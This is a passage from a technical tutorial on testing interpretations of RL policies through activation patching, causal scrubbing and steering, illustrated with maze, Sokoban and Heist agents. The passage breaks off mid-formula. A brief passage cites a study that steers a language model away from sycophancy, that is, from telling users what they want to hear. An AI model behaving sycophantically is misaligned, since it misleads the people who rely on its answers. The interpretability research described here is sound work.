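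Patching can distinguish between these explanations. We use a maze without cheese as the base and the same maze with cheese on the target square as the source, with the mouse in the same position in both. Patching all 128 channels must reproduce the source's action probabilities exactly, because the later layers receive no other input. Patching only the eleven channels gives them the activations that real cheese produces, without any tuning. If the result is close to that of real cheese, the problem was in the hand-made edits. If a large gap remains, the other 117 channels carry the missing information, and patching them in a few at a time would show which ones carry it.

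The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route between the start and the top-right corner, although they raised the path probability at every distance. The label "where the cheese is" predicts that the mouse will treat the edited position as it treats real cheese, and the unedited policy tends to ignore real cheese when it is far from the corner. A weaker effect far from the corner is therefore consistent with the label.

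### Subtracting the cheese works, adding it does not

The cheese vector is the difference between a layer's activations with and without cheese. In 100 mazes, subtracting it at every step greatly reduced the probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect. Mini and colleagues also computed a "top-right vector" by opening a path to a higher square in the top-right corner of a maze and subtracting the original maze's activations from those for the edited maze. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. Adjusting the strength of either vector made little difference.

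Some arithmetic suggests why. Both vectors come from runs with the mouse on its starting square. At that square, subtracting the cheese vector gives

h(cheese) − [h(cheese) − h(no cheese)] = h(no cheese)

which are exactly the activations for the maze without cheese. Adding the top-right vector likewise gives exactly the activations for the maze with the extra path. The two edits that work are therefore swaps of the whole layer from a real source, at least at the start. The two that fail produce activations that need not belong to any maze:

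| Edit | What it amounts to at the starting square | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | The maze without cheese | Less cheese-seeking |
| Add the cheese vector | The cheese signal twice over | None |
| Add the top-right vector | The maze with the extra path | More corner-seeking |
| Subtract the top-right vector | An extra path removed where there was none | None |

Once the mouse has moved, the subtraction is no longer exact, because the activations change while the vector stays fixed. Even so, subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the image, though in one of the mazes shown it clearly did not. Adding random numbers of similar size made the policy incoherent, so disturbance alone does not explain the effect. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in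 the first maze.

These results fit the label "there is cheese here". Removing the signal hides the cheese, and placing it in an empty spot, as the edit to channel 55 does, creates a new target. Adding it where there is already cheese gives the later layers no new information. If the vector represented how strongly the mouse should pursue the cheese, adding it should help in mazes where the mouse would otherwise ignore the cheese. The evidence for the label is only moderate, since a pursuit signal could also have a maximum that ordinary cheese already reaches. The vector also changes the whole layer, so these results are not specific to the eleven channels.

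### A belief about the cheese or a motive to seek it

The researchers first presented channel 55 as part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivation". One reader asked why it was not the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The reader argued that moving the cheese should change the agent's model of the world rather than its motivation, and that channel 55 changes as such a model would.

One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a target, which depends on the cheese's position if there is any cheese. On this definition, changing where the network represents the cheese as being is one way of changing its motivation. The researcher added that any motive must eventually reduce to operations that do not look like motives, so the fact that channel 55 only marks a position is not an objection. A colleague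 noted that the channels are not interchangeable. Edits to channels 55 and 88 had similar effects, but an edit to channel 42 worked only in certain parts of the maze, as if each channel started a slightly different computation that favours moving to the cheese under different conditions.

The reader accepted the reduction but thought the distinction still mattered for control. In a more capable agent that makes complicated plans, changing a belief would not reliably produce a particular kind of behaviour, because what the agent does with a belief depends on everything else it is trying to do. The reader would reserve the word "values" for parts of an agent that allow such control. The researcher agreed that editing beliefs would not scale to such agents and said the aim had been to understand how learned motives are built.

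This dispute is partly about the definition of "motive". If a motive includes every step that leads the mouse to the cheese, channel 55 is part of it whatever an experiment finds. But an experiment can test whether the channels carry only a position or also how strongly to pursue the cheese there.

The matched swap suits this question because the mouse does not always pursue the cheese. We find pairs of mazes with the cheese in the same square, where the mouse goes to the cheese in the first maze but to the corner in the second, perhaps because the walk to the cheese is longer there. We then patch the activations of the eleven channels from the first maze into the second. If the channels encode only the cheese's position, the mouse should still go to the corner. If they also encode how strongly the mouse pursues the cheese, the patch should make it more likely to go to the cheese, and the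 reverse patch should make it less likely to do so in the first maze.

The 11 per cent figure comes from swaps of this general kind, so it limits how much strength of pursuit the channels can pass on. Sorting those swaps by what the mouse did in the source maze would help show whether its behaviour changed to match. Changes that mostly followed the source's choice would favour the view that the channels carry a motive, while changes that went either way would suggest that the swaps only disturbed the policy.

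The network's structure favours interpreting the feature as a belief about the cheese's position, at least in large mazes. At this depth, a pixel in the middle of the image can affect only a 10 by 10 block of a channel's 16 by 16 grid, so each activation depends only on maze squares within about eight squares in any direction. The activation at the cheese's position therefore cannot depend on a wall 15 squares away, even though such a wall may determine how far the mouse must walk to the cheese and whether it pursues it. Later layers must combine the cheese's position with information about the rest of the maze.

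A different training task would separate the two more cleanly. Suppose a coloured border tells the mouse whether the cheese is worth +10 or −10. With a red border, the mouse learns to keep away from it. The labels then make opposite predictions:

| Swap into a maze with a red border | Channels hold a position | Channels hold a motive |
|---|---|---|
| From a maze with a green border and the cheese in the same place | The mouse still avoids the cheese | The mouse approaches the cheese |
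| From a maze with a red border and the cheese elsewhere | The mouse avoids the new place | The mouse avoids the new place |

Only the first row distinguishes between the labels. In the original task, cheese was always worth having, so the task did not require the network to keep the two quantities separate.

### Scoring the policy against an algorithm

The swaps so far test one feature at a time. Causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues develop, extends them to a whole proposed explanation. The explanation is a simple algorithm with named variables, and an alignment assigns each variable to a part of the network. To make the same swap in both, we patch the aligned part of the network from a source input and give the algorithm's variable the value it would have on that source. If the algorithm is a faithful simplification, it should produce the same output as the network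 for every base and source. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an *interchange intervention* and treat "activation patch" as a synonym.

Geiger and colleagues' worked example is a network that receives two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm first works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. In the base input, the first pair is two triangles and the second is a triangle and a square. Only the first pair matches, so the output is "false". We then replace the algorithm's variable for the first pair with its value from a source input whose first pair is a square and a triangle, which do not match. Both variables now indicate a mismatch, so the algorithm's output becomes "true", although the base input has not changed. A network that computes the answer in this way must also switch to "true" when we patch the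 corresponding units. With three shapes, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 combinations of base and source for each variable. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow the algorithm, and its output matched the algorithm's for all of them.

Trained networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so the usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The two-unit policy has only four combinations. The algorithm is "store the goal's side, then go there", so it goes to the source's side:

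| Goal in base / goal in source | Algorithm | Policy with A swapped | Policy with B swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left / left | Left | Left | Left |
| Left / right | Right | Right | Left |
| Right / left | Left | Left | Right |
| Right / right | Right | Right | Right |

A scores 4 out of 4. B scores 2 out of 4, although it has no influence, because half the swaps require no change. If nine out of ten sources had the goal on the same side as the base, B would score 90 per cent. Accuracy therefore means little unless we compare it with the score for making no swap, or report the cases that require a change separately.

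The maze study's 40 per cent is not an accuracy of this kind, since it counts changes without asking whether they were the right ones. Computing one does not require a theory of when the mouse ignores cheese, because the policy can supply the prediction. We move the cheese in the base maze to the source's position and record the most probable action, then check whether the swap produces the same action. Suppose that moving the cheese changes the action in 100 of the 200 mazes. Two very different outcomes would both give 80 changes, or 40 per cent:

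| | Correct changes, where moving the cheese changes the action | Mistaken changes, where it does not | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels carry the cheese's position | 72 of 100 | 8 of 100 | (72 + 92) / 200 = 82% |
| Channels cause general confusion | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | (40 + 60) / 200 = 50% |

Making no swap would also score 50 per cent. The low rate of change when the cheese is in the same place makes the second outcome unlikely for the real channels, but we cannot infer the accuracy from that rate.

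Geiger and colleagues also explain why a successful edit by hand is weaker evidence than a successful swap. If swaps work, the experimenter can control the network through the feature, but being able to control it by hand does not imply that swaps would work. A hand-made edit can use values that no input produces. It can even act through activations that are identical for every input, such as those of a dead unit, where a swap would have no effect. The +5.5 edit to channel 55 would be open to this doubt on its own, but the swaps of the eleven channels used values from real mazes and support the same conclusion. Swaps that use values from real inputs can still mislead when they change a single direction in a layer rather than whole channels.

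### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned the matched swap into a general procedure for testing an explanation of a network. The experimenter first writes down which parts of the network matter, what each one represents, and which parts feed into which. The procedure then replaces every activation, working back from the output to the input. For a part that is supposed to represent something, the new value comes from a random input on which that thing is the same, while the new value for a supposedly irrelevant part can come from any input. If the explanation is correct, the network should perform about as well as before, because the explanation implies that none of these replacements matters.

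A matched swap of unit B alone changes nothing, so the claim "B holds the side of the goal" would pass this test. Scrubbing tests the fuller claim that B holds the side and nothing else matters, by also replacing the parts that the claim treats as irrelevant. It takes B from a level with the goal on the same side and A from a random level. A then holds the wrong side half the time, and the average probability of moving towards the goal falls from 0.88 to 0.50, so the fuller claim fails. Testing the same claim about A leaves the probability at 0.88.

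For the maze network, the corresponding claim is that of the 128 channels, only the eleven carry information about the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues applied the idea only to those eleven. To test the other 117, we would leave the eleven alone and patch the rest from the same maze with the cheese elsewhere. If the claim is true, the mouse should behave as though the cheese had not moved. Mini and colleagues found that real cheese attracts the mouse more strongly than any edit, which suggests that the claim would fail.

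Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. Performance was scaled so that the intact network scores 100 per cent and random labels score 0. Scrubbing with a general claim about which components matter, plus a claim about the inputs to some of them, gave a score of 88 per cent. Replacing the second claim with a different one gave 84 per cent, and combining all the claims gave 72 per cent. More specific explanations tend to score lower because they permit more replacements. In a two-layer language model, a simple account of how the model continues repeated text recovered 35 per cent of the performance, and a more complicated one recovered 86 per cent.

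The meaning of such a score is disputed. One of the people who devised it wrote in the comments a few months later that they regretted having thought the numbers were easy to interpret. An explanation that scores 50 per cent might be mostly right but missing some minor factors, or it might be basically wrong. The author proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the network fail. In a later comment, the author still considered the measure the most reasonable one available, but said that the poor scores of existing explanations had helped persuade the group to stop working on interpretability. Another commenter replied that explanations of some very small networks had done well on the test. The method may therefore suit a small policy better than a large language model.

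In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on artificial graphs with known structure. It could identify correct explanations and measure how wrong an incorrect one was, but they found limitations.

Redwood Research lists several limitations of its method, some of which matter for policies. The method requires sources to match exactly, which is easy for "the cheese is in this square" but awkward for a continuous quantity such as the speed of a ball in Pong. The experimenter can sort speeds into bands, but the swaps then also test whether the policy ignores differences within a band. The data may also contain no suitable source, though this is less of a problem in games where the experimenter can build levels than it is for text.

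A false explanation can also score well. Suppose one part of a policy pushes the mouse towards the cheese and another part holds it back in certain mazes. If going to the cheese is right in every test maze, scrambling the restraining part can only help, and an explanation that leaves it out will look complete. An explanation in which every detail of the input matters always gets a perfect score, because it permits no replacements.

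Finally, scrubbing cannot separate two labels that always agree in the data, because they select the same sources. The labels for the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun are an example. To separate them, the experimenter again needs constructed levels, both as bases and as sources.

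## Pushing the feature towards a chosen value

Patching can only insert values that the policy produces in some real situation. If an experimenter wants an agent to take a route that it never takes, there may be no suitable value to copy. In *steering*, the experimenter instead pushes the feature towards a chosen value and checks whether behaviour changes as the label predicts. Because the experimenter can choose any value, it is easy to find a push that changes behaviour for reasons unrelated to the label, so steering needs stricter controls than patching.

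### Adding a vector or setting a level

The simplest method adds a vector *v*, multiplied by a strength α, to the hidden layer:

h′ = h + αv

Adding a vector to the activations shifts the feature by the same amount whatever its starting value. The vector may be a probe's weights or a difference between activations, like the cheese vector of Mini and colleagues. In the two-unit policy with the goal on the left, adding 2 to A raises it from −1 to 1, and P(right) rises from 0.12 to 0.88. With the goal on the right, the same edit raises A to 3, a value it never takes in play.

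Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, avoid this by making the smallest edit that brings a probe's output up to a set level. Let *p* be the probe's weight vector and *t* the target level. Any part of the edit perpendicular to *p* would make it longer without changing the output, so the shortest edit runs along *p*:

h′ = h + [max(0, t − p · h) / ‖p‖²] p

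Suppose *p* is (3, 4) and *h* is (1, 0), so the output is 3. To reach a target of 13, we add 0.4 times *p* to *h*, which changes *h* to (2.2, 1.6). If the output is already above 13, the edit does nothing. Adding all of *p* always raises the output by ‖p‖², which is 25 here, so the output would be 28.

Even the smallest edit that gives a probe a chosen output can change units that don't affect the policy's behaviour. A probe on the two-unit policy might give A and B equal weight, with *p* = (1, 1). When the goal is on the left, the probe's output is −2, and raising it to 2 moves both units from −1 to 1. P(right) rises to 0.88, but only because A changed. So a successful push along a probe's direction does not show that every unit in that direction affects the policy's behaviour.

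### A Sokoban agent with a memory

Much of the best evidence on steering small policies comes from Sokoban. The usual board has 8 by 8 squares, four boxes and four targets. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next. It runs through its three layers three times before each move. Each layer's main memory, called the cell state, holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. The design doesn't require the agent to plan, but the agent solves more levels if the experimenter makes it stand still for a few steps before its first move.

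In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues trained probes for the agent's next step onto each square and for the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square. Each possible answer, including "never", has its own weight vector of 32 numbers, which the researchers could add to the memory at any square.

### Sending the agent the long way round

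The experiment used levels with a short route and a long one, where the unedited agent takes the short route. In one type, the agent has to walk to a part of the board that contains all the boxes and targets. In the other, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along either route. The edit added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step. It also added a direction vector to the square at the start of the long route until the agent had moved onto that square or pushed the box off it.

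An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, the researchers used vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar length. They tested five trained and five random probes on 200 levels of each type. These are the mean success rates in per cent, with the standard deviation over the five probes:

| Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
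| Agent's route, trained | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 0.0 |
| Agent's route, random | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 |
| Box's route, trained | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 80.6 ± 2.4 |
| Box's route, random | 31.5 ± 13.9 | 30.9 ± 25.8 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The trained vectors did better in every test, but the random vectors often worked too. One likely reason is that the edit disturbs every square of the short route at every step. If almost any disturbance there makes the agent avoid that route, it will take the only other one. The random vectors were added to the same squares, so comparing the two separates the effect of the vector's direction from that of the disturbance. The box result in layer 3 is the most convincing evidence that direction matters, because random vectors almost never worked there.

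The spread of 32.7 points is a warning to anyone who tries a single random vector. Let μ be the mean of the five success rates, σ² their variance and M the highest of them. No rate exceeds M, so the mean of their squares is at most Mμ, and therefore

σ² ≤ μ(M − μ), or M ≥ μ + σ²/μ

For the agent's route in layer 1, μ is 33.7 and σ² is at least 855, so at least one random vector succeeded in at least 59 per cent of the levels. By the same argument applied to the failures, at least one succeeded in at most 21 per cent. An experimenter with only one random vector could have found that the trained vectors beat it by less than 36 points or by more than 73, depending on which vector was drawn.

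The 200 levels of each type also have limited variety, because the researchers designed only 25 and made eight versions of each by rotation and reflection. These versions show whether an edit works in every orientation, but they add little evidence about whether it works in other layouts.

A further test was whether adding vectors could make the agent play better. In these levels, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing it straight onto the target blocks the way to another box. The agent solved none of 200 such levels unaided, though it solved most of them after standing still for a few steps. Adding the right vectors at the corridor's entrance let it solve levels without the extra time. Such gains are harder to explain as general damage, but the comparison with random vectors still mattered because, in layer 2, vectors for the box's direction did no better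 than random ones, while vectors for the agent's direction worked very well.

### How hard to push

A dose-response curve plots the effect against the strength of the edit. In the two-unit policy with the goal on the left, adding 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 to A gives P(right) values of 0.12, 0.27, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.998. Most of the change happens while A is between −1 and 1, its usual range. Subtracting from A with the goal on the right gives the mirror image. If a feature's label is correct, we should expect a similar curve in each direction, unless the feature or the behaviour is already at its limit.

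Trained networks also tend to break down when the push is too strong. Bush and colleagues found that their edits succeeded less often when they were too weak or too strong. Editing more squares of the long route helped at low strengths but hurt at high ones. They suggest that strong edits produce activations the agent doesn't normally have, which can cause several kinds of false result.

Reporting α alone does not tell a reader whether a push was strong, because layers differ in scale. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, a study of language models, divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the layer's activations:

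η = ‖αv‖ / mean ‖h‖

The size of a push on a single feature is often clearer in standard deviations of the feature's values during play. If those values have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, setting the feature to 7 puts it two standard deviations above the mean, which is unusual but not extreme.

Another approach is to fix how much the action probabilities may change. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, set a budget ε for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and steered action probabilities and choose

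α = √(2ε / vᵀFv)

Here vᵀFv is the mean square of the rate at which the log-probability of an action changes as the activations move along *v*. For a push on A, vᵀFv is 0.42, so a budget of 0.1 gives a strength of 0.69. The formula is approximate and works best for small changes.

For unit B, vᵀFv is zero, so no strength would use up the budget. Matching vectors in this way is therefore a poor test of whether a feature affects the action at all, since it would push very hard along a direction that has little effect. It is better suited to testing which actions a feature makes more likely, because the experimenter can compare two vectors that change the probabilities equally.

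### Good predictions with little effect

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC agent, with 1.29 million parameters, and tested it on hard Sokoban levels from a standard collection. They criticise simply adding a probe's weights as imprecise and say they needed the smallest-edit method to see effects on these levels. To steer a box up, for example, they raised the probe's output for "up" to the target level and set its outputs for the other directions and "never" to zero.

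Besides the two kinds of direction, they trained probes for which box the agent will move next and which target it will fill next. An F1 score measures how well each probe predicts. It combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases that the probe finds, and it reaches 100 per cent only if both are perfect. The effect is the share of edits after which the agent acted as the edited label said:

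| Label | F1 score | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Next-box probes predicted better than agent-direction probes but had a smaller effect. Box-direction probes had the best F1 score by 12 points, and their effect was nine times that of the next-box probes. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much its feature influences the agent. Someone who knows where every box will go can work out which one the agent will move next, so the next-box probe may be detecting a by-product of the plan for the boxes.

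For the best-case column, the researchers tried all three alternatives to what the agent was going to do in each case and counted a success if any of them worked. They introduced this measure because the agent seemed to resist edits that would get a box stuck, for example by pushing it against a wall it could not be moved away from.

The best-case figures alone do not support that explanation, because at least one success is more likely in three attempts than in one, even if the alternatives do not differ. If each attempt succeeded independently at the average rate *q*, at least one of three would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − q)³. For the four labels in the table, this gives 87, 20, 16 and 13 per cent, which is close to the observed figures. A direct test would compare the average effect of edits that would get a box stuck with the average effect of edits that would not.

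The failures also do not show that the agent ignores the features. The researchers edited the memory only at the square of the box, target or agent in question, and they suggest that the memory at other squares still held the old plan. If so, the edit conflicted with the memory at neighbouring squares. The later study *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes individual channels that mark the squares from which the agent will move in a given direction.

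### Why one vector works in one study and hardly in the other

Vectors for the agent's direction succeeded in up to 98.8 per cent of the hand-made levels but in only 7.1 per cent of the cases from hard levels. The figures are not directly comparable, because success in a hand-made level meant solving the whole level by the long route, while success in a hard level meant making the intended change in a single movement. Random vectors succeeded in about 30 per cent of the hand-made levels.

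The edits also differed. The study of hard levels edited a single square, while Bush and colleagues blocked the whole short route with "never" vectors. When they left these out and edited only the long route, success fell, much more for the agent's route than for the box's. They suggest that the agent finds its own path largely by avoiding squares marked "never". If so, editing a single square would make little use of this avoidance.

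Taufeeque and colleagues offer another explanation, based on a few levels they built by hand. In one, the agent can reach a box by two equally good paths, and editing its planned direction determines which one it takes. In levels with many possible paths, the agent-direction vectors had less influence, and the box-direction vectors guided the agent better. They conclude that the agent relies on its plan for the boxes when it has one and uses its own planned direction as secondary guidance.

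A constructed policy shows how large the difference could be. Let *b* be the direction that the plan for the boxes requires and *g* the agent's own planned direction, each −1 for left and +1 for right, with *b* = 0 if the boxes do not settle the matter. Let

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(4b + g))

| Situation | P(right) with g = 1 | P(right) with g = −1 | Effect of reversing g |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boxes leave both ways open (b = 0) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
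| The boxes require going right (b = 1) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The weight on *g* is the same in both rows. In the hand-made levels about the agent's route, all the boxes are at the far end of both paths, so the plan for the boxes doesn't determine which path the agent takes. In hard levels, the agent usually has to stand on a particular side of a particular box, which determines most of its movements.

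This account fits both studies, but they also used differently trained agents and read different parts of the memory. We could separate these explanations by making the single-square edit in the hand-made levels and the whole-route edit in hard levels, using the same agent for both. If the boxes explain the difference, the type of level should matter more than the type of edit.

Even the box-direction vectors did not give the agent a lasting new plan. In an almost empty level, it followed the edits for four steps, then switched to a new, shorter route when the edits stopped. The edited feature influenced each move, but the agent kept recomputing the feature from the board.

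### Vectors that describe the outcome

Steering can also fail because the experimenter has the wrong vector. Poupart and colleagues trained a small network to cross a grid by either an upper or a lower route, and it took the upper one 43 per cent of the time. They averaged the activations over runs on each route and added the difference between the averages, which should have favoured the upper route. The network took the upper route 41 per cent of the time with this vector and 45 per cent of the time with a random one.

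This network has no memory, so its activations depend only on what it currently observes. At the fork, a run that is about to go up and a run that is about to go down therefore have identical activations. The average activations for the two kinds of run differ only because of the squares after the fork, so the vector describes where the agent is once it has chosen. A DRC agent can hold a plan in memory before it reaches a fork, so the same method has a better chance of finding a vector that represents the upcoming choice.

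The researchers found a vector that worked by using gradients:

v = mean of (G − b) ∇ₕ log π(a | o)

G is the reward for taking the desired route, and *b* is an estimate of the reward expected regardless of the action taken. The gradient ∇ₕ log π(*a* | *o*) is the direction in the hidden layer that most increases the log-probability of the action taken. With this vector, the network took the upper route 82 per cent of the time. Retraining the network's weights for the same purpose achieved 86 per cent.

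In the two-unit policy, the gradient vector points entirely along A, because pushing B changes no action probability. This makes it useful alongside a probe, whose vector points equally along A and B. But if pushing along the gradient vector changes the policy's behaviour, that is not evidence for any label given to the vector, because the method finds whatever the later layers respond to. That could well be a unit that never varies in ordinary play.

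### Shifting a whole layer in Heist

Heist is a maze game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. A researcher trained a network with five convolutional layers on this game and compared runs that were identical except for the object at the end of the path. The same channels were active in every run, and their average activations rose and fell together but at different levels for different objects. The researcher proposed that the activation level encodes which object comes next.

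To test this, the researcher built a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one object in each arm, and added the same number to every activation in a layer. Without an edit, the agent went to the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 in a late convolutional layer sent it to the green key 94 per cent of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52 per cent of the time. The agent could still find its way around the maze.

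The researcher also found why the level might change over a game. In the late layer, strongly negative activations mark regions that the agent still has to visit, and they rise to nearly zero once it has collected the object there. For example, the average of one channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Adding a positive number therefore makes the layer's activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next.

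This explains the move to green but not why a negative number favours red. The researcher is unsure why, and says it is hard to know in advance which offset will lead to which object. In an earlier layer, adding just 0.30 sent the agent to the red key 75 per cent of the time. Because the researcher finds the right offset by trying many, the result shows that this edit can control the agent, but it is weaker evidence for the label than a correct prediction made beforehand would be.

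A uniform offset is also a larger edit than it seems. Adding *c* to each of *d* activations adds a vector of length c√d, so adding 4.8 to each of 1,000 activations adds a vector of length 152. A good control would add 4.8 to a random half of the activations and subtract it from the rest. This edit has the same length and changes each activation by the same amount, but leaves their average unchanged.

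The researcher also set single channels to chosen values at one place in the maze. Most of the edits that redirected the agent needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations. The researcher regards these edits as evidence about what the network's weights can do, not about how the network normally operates.

Setting activations to zero gave better evidence. When the researcher did this in three regions of the cross-shaped maze, the agent went to the remaining region every time, although nothing blocked its way to the others. Zero is close to what the network normally produces after the agent collects an object, though it may be unusual while a key is still visible. The researcher then moved the objects between the arms, and the agent avoided the edited region whichever object was in it. This favours the label "this place is still worth visiting" over "the blue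 key is here".

The researcher doubts that the uniform offset is equally strong evidence. The offset mimics the effect of a different stage of the game and reliably redirects the agent, but possibly not through the mechanism that normally selects the next target.

### Choosing the control vectors

The Sokoban studies show why a steering result needs a comparison, and there are several to choose from. Each rules out a different explanation:

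| Control vector | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random direction, same length | Any push of this size would do |
| Random direction with the same natural variance | Any direction the network normally uses would do |
| Vector for another label, built in the same way | The method produces vectors that have this effect whatever the label |

A random direction of the same length is a weak baseline in a large layer. Its cosine with any given direction is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d in *d* dimensions. The standard deviation is 0.18 for the 32 numbers at one square of a DRC layer, but only about 0.006 for the 32,768 activations in the middle of the maze network. If the later layers of the maze network respond to only a few directions, a random vector will have only a small component along them.

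To find control directions, we can subtract the activations in one randomly drawn situation from those in another, repeat this many times, and keep the directions along which activations vary about as much as they do along the feature. We then push along each control direction by the same number of standard deviations as along the feature. If the standard deviation along the feature is five times that along a typical random direction, a push of the same length along the random direction would cover five times as many standard deviations.

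The most direct test of the feature's meaning is to add vectors for other labels. In Sokoban, we could add the "up", "down", "left" and "right" vectors to the same square and count how often the agent moves in each direction. If the vectors only disrupt the agent's behaviour, all four should produce a similar mix of moves.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compared several kinds of control in a language model, Qwen3-14B. They built a vector from 128 pairs of examples to make the model less sycophantic, which means less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. They adjusted the strength of every vector so that it changed the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. The real vector had an effect of 4.23 on their scale:

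| 320 control vectors of each kind | Effect exceeded by 5% of them | Stronger than the real vector | Cosine with it of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Built from the same pairs, swapping the examples in a random half or so | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

The harder controls came much closer to the real vector. But a control built from the same pairs may contain much of the feature itself. All four that beat the real vector had cosines above 0.80 with it. In the two-unit policy, the difference between a level with the goal on the right and one with it on the left is always (2, 2). Swapping a pair changes its difference to (−2, −2). Unless the differences cancel exactly, scaling their average to the usual length gives the real vector or its opposite. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the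 cosines between the controls and the real vector.

### Selecting on one set of levels and testing on another

An experimenter who tries eight strengths at each of three layers runs 24 tests. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 71 per cent of the time. To avoid this, the experimenter can choose the layer, squares and strength on one set of levels, then test them unchanged on levels that played no part in the choice. By removing channels that were not needed, the researcher in the Heist study found 13 of 32 that were enough to repel the agent from a region. A set found this way has to be tested on new mazes to establish whether it works in general.

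Raj followed such a procedure with four language models and seven behaviours. The effects on new examples had a rank correlation of 0.945 with those on the examples used for selection. Side effects were less predictable. Raj selected only edits that kept the loss of accuracy on three other tests within a limit. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5 per cent of the edits both had the intended effect and stayed within the limit on new data. With a limit of three points, 72.7 per cent did. For a policy, a similar limit could apply to the share of ordinary levels that the steered agent solves.

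We should also choose the best strength for each control vector on the selection levels, then compare all the vectors on the test levels. If we used the best strength for the feature's vector on every control, the comparison would favour the feature's vector, because we would have tried several strengths for it and only one for each control.

### How many control vectors are enough

Suppose we test *n* control vectors and *k* of them have at least as strong an effect as the feature's vector. If the feature's vector were just another draw from the same source as the controls, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1. The chance of a rank this high is then

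p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

The lowest possible *p* is 0.50 with one control and 0.17 with five. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 controls, all weaker than the feature's vector. The 1 in the numerator stands for the feature's vector. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), many programs leave out this 1, which makes *p* too small by about 1/*n* and can make it zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact.

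Nineteen controls are a bare minimum, because a single control as strong as the feature's vector raises *p* to 0.10. If 2 per cent of all possible controls were that strong, a test with 19 controls would miss the 0.05 threshold about a third of the time. A test with 99 controls can include up to four that strong and still reach the threshold, which it would do about 95 per cent of the time.

Stricter thresholds need more controls. Luo and colleagues wanted to reach a p-value of 0.01 against each of their three kinds of control, after correcting for the three comparisons. With 100 controls of each kind, the lowest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so they used 320 of each. None of the vectors in random directions beat the real one, which gives a p-value of 1/321, or 0.009 after correction. Four of the vectors built from the same pairs did beat it, which gives 5/321, or 0.016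 even before correction, so the real vector failed that comparison.

Testing more steering levels does not make up for having few random control vectors. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) describes steering a language model up and down on a label called "social", with one random vector as the control. At one strength, the random vector lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with the random vector, the real one raised the behaviour by 23.7 points when steering up and lowered it by 17.8 when steering down. Compared with no steering, it raised the behaviour by 17.1 points and lowered it by 24.4. More samples would measure that random vector's effect more precisely but would not show whether other random vectors have the same effect.

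The five trained probes for the Sokoban agent learned the same label from the same data, and their success rates differ by at most a few points, so they should not be counted as five separate vectors. The comparison is closer to one trained vector against five random ones, for which the smallest possible *p* is 0.17. Running 99 random vectors on the same levels would need no further training and would show how often a random vector does as well as the trained ones.

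## How an intervention can give a false positive

A steering vector can change a policy's behaviour even if the policy doesn't use the feature, because the edit can act through a pathway that the policy never uses in play. Comparing the vector with enough random ones can show that an arbitrary edit wouldn't usually have the same effect, but it can't rule out this kind of false positive.

### A silent unit

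Give the two-unit policy a new unit, D, that stays at 0 in every situation the policy meets:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2A + 0B + 4D))

D has a large weight but never varies, so the policy behaves exactly as before. Now suppose an experimenter suspects that a direction, and not a single unit, holds the side of the goal. *Subspace patching* swaps only that direction between two levels. For a direction *v* of length 1, the edited state is

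h′ = h_base + [v · (h_source − h_base)] v

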